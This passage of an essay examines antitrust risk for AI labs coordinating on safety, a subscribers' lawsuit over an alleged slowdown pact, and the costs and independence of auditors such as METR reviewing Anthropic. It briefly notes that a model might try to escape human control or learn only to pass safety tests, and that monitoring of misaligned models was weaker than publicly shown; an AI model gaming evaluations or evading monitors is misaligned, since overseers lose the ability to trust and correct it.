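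There can be little difference between deciding alone and making an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but would probably need the other project's consent to assist it, which would create an agreement between them.

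Sharing safety findings carries the least antitrust risk. A company that publishes a method on its own has agreed to nothing. Companies that exchange findings in private probably do have an agreement, but a court would normally apply the rule of reason and could count better testing as a benefit. The risk grows if they also share information such as release dates, because a company that knows its rivals' plans can decide how hard to compete. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes qualifying joint research safer by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason and by limiting successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. A 2015 law also created an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which might cover some AI research.

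Courts generally judge common standards under the rule of reason too. A standard becomes a problem when it shuts out competitors, as a very expensive test might. It is easier to defend if anyone can use it and each company decides for itself when to release a model.

A joint slowdown is the hardest case. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court might treat it as a limit on output, which is normally illegal per se. He quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* on the high probability that such limits are anticompetitive. In that case, though, the Court applied the rule of reason instead, because college teams have to agree on some things to compete at all. It still ruled against the NCAA.

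The legal risk of a slowdown depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and high if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor carry a risk somewhere in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead worries most that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also give a plaintiff proof of an agreement and its terms.

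A court might not accept safety as a defense of the companies' agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. AI developers could reply that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought their products, so competition for customers gives them too little reason to prevent it. That is a better argument than the engineers had, since a client who hires an engineer has a stake in the building. But it is an argument for regulation, and a court may well leave that to Congress.

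If the companies lose an antitrust suit, they could owe very large damages. Suppose a slowdown leaves 10 million subscribers each $30 worse off. The subscribers' total loss is $300 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $900 million. Adding members to the agreement doesn't reduce the most that each company could owe, because a court can make any one of them pay the whole sum.

### The subscribers' suit

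On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

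The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei's essay is the proposal. He wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

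The plaintiffs use both men's positions against them, presenting the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that openly asks whether a plan is lawful will be worse off than one that keeps quiet.

The plaintiffs don't dispute that the companies' safety concerns are sincere, but they still need to show an actual commitment, and praise for a rival's essay doesn't commit a company to releasing models later. Hassabis, for example, endorsed the essay's direction but said the details needed work. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it describes joint work, though companies can work together on safety without slowing down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. That is harder because Anthropic's models were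 improving unusually fast that autumn, although they might have improved even faster without the alleged agreement.

Press reports from September cover only the filing of the suit. A federal court would usually decide next whether the complaint describes a plausible agreement, and that decision alone can take many months.

### Is the legal risk overstated?

Altman's position is persuasive for anything a company can do without a promise from its rivals, such as hiring an auditor. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

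Most of the antitrust experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption for competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. The most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help instead. One expert warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought that agencies could correct bad guidance more easily than Congress could correct a bad law. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many answered, so their replies are better evidence of which arguments specialists find convincing than of how common each view is.

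Felstead argues that uncertainty by itself deters cooperation. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, even over an agreement that would probably survive it. Suppose joint testing is worth $40 million to a company, and its lawyers see a 5 percent chance of a $900 million judgment. The expected loss is $45 million, so the company stays out. Safer AI also benefits everybody, while only the companies that sign risk being sued.

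There is little evidence that this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models in 2025 but focused on ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have feared regulators, but rivals also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from each other. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports from experience in the field that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, both legally and socially. But all four defendants in the subscribers' suit signed the White House accord 11 days after the suit was filed. The threat of litigation evidently didn't stop them from making public promises about audits, at least with the president as host. It may still have discouraged them from making a promise about speed, which the accord doesn't include.

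The federal government could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, later became the FTC's chair and, as Stan reports, is a vice chair of the administration's AI task force. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains the department's view of a specific plan. But neither guidelines nor a letter would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued.

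Guidance therefore seems enough for sharing findings and setting standards, which are probably lawful already, but it is a weak basis for a joint limit on the speed of development. The research act mentioned above excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it, perhaps to allow temporary pauses after a specific danger appears. Congress could also order developers to stop at certain thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and the oil firms at Yates, in Texas, asked the state to enforce their production limits for much the same reason.

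### What rivals can see of each other

A lawful agreement still needs some way to tell whether members are keeping it. Anyone can test a released model, and companies publish test results and reports on their models' risks. Outsiders can also estimate a company's computing power from its data centres, electricity supply and chip purchases, but they can't tell from this how the company divides it among serving customers, training new models and safety research.

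Rivals can also learn little from a released model about what a company has since built. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, its rate of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. A company could therefore break a speed limit for months before its rivals saw the result.

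A company's safety effort is even harder to observe. A company can say that it monitors its models closely or has trained them to be honest, but Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, thinks such statements are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that passes the tests may have learned only to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as they can before anyone tries to certify that companies meet a standard. Publication would also let rivals copy what works without exchanging information privately.

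### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, with very different amounts of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, the reviewers had access only to the internal version of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing.

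Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Even the modest access was useful, because examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

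The November assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

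With access to Anthropic's private figures, METR could check one of the company's public statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was technically defensible but would have given readers the wrong impression.

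The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

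METR could not measure the speed precisely, and said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If an agreement had capped each company at 1.5 times, METR's best estimate would put Anthropic well over the cap, but a company accused of cheating could point out that 1.3 would be within it. Companies would also have to agree on how to measure speed. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, but companies could still speed up by finding more efficient methods.

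METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed from the public version a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible concern in a race, and giving rivals detailed research plans could also create antitrust problems. But rivals asked to slow down because of an evaluator's report would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence behind it.

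### Who checks and who pays

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about 28 weeks of one person's work, or about 2.5 people working full time. Keeping a team of that size at each developer all year would take 10 people for four developers and about 28 for eleven. Designing the tests and keeping them up to date also takes people, but it takes much the same effort however many developers use the tests. The table assumes 20 people for this work, a figure chosen only for illustration.

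| Developers | Staff if each has a separate auditor | Staff of one shared body | Shared staff per developer | Each developer's share of the body's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 90 | 30 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 6 | 135 | 35 | 5.8 | 17% |
| 11 | 248 | 48 | 4.3 | 9% |

As with the village forest guard, most of the saving from sharing a checker comes when the first few members join. In a larger group, the checker also depends less on any one member's money.

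Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. This is quick to set up, and no company can leave the others to pay. The total cost rises in proportion to the number of developers, unless several of them use the same audit firm. The main weakness is that an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to please the client. Having more developers would make an audit firm less dependent on each client, but developers could shop around for a lenient auditor if there were also more audit firms. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.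 AI developers could copy this arrangement, although pollution is far easier to measure than the risk of losing control of a model.

Embedded evaluators see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment apart from free use of its models. This protects METR's independence, but donors have to fund the work, and they would need to give more for each developer that joined.

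Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. The essay appeared before METR's autumn reviews, in which METR was willing to contradict Anthropic. Gyges is still right that METR lacks authority, since it couldn't publish the evidence that Anthropic removed or order the company to change anything. An evaluator that works with several developers has a somewhat stronger position, because losing one of them wouldn't end its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot study, so one evaluator can examine four rivals. However, working with more developers wouldn't reduce the social ties, and it might stretch the same small pool of experts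 further.

A shared standards body would cost each developer the least. With four equal members, though, each supplies a quarter of the budget and could do serious damage by leaving. With eleven, one departure hardly matters, but the members will take longer to agree on a test, and developers outside the body can use its published standards for free. The members also share an interest in rules that are easy for them and hard for newcomers. Outside directors and open membership would reduce that danger and make the body easier to defend in an antitrust case.

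A government agency has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, and a company can't cancel its access. It could cover its costs through taxes or a compulsory levy, so no developer could free ride on the others' payments. Each new developer would add little more than the cost of another team. The agency's independence depends less on the number of developers, but if only two or three companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, it has to recruit from them, and its staff may hope to return to them. Politicians can also interfere with an agency more easily than with a nonprofit. One of the Chamber's experts, who supported using business review letters, wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

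A combination may work better than any of these alone. A law could require access and set the levy, and the agency could assign specialist evaluators to do the technical work instead of letting the companies choose them. That would avoid most of the antitrust risk and much of the auditor's temptation to please the client. But an American agency can't inspect Alibaba or DeepSeek without China's consent, and China would want to inspect American developers in return. The two governments would then have to decide how much of their companies' most valuable research to show each other's inspectors.
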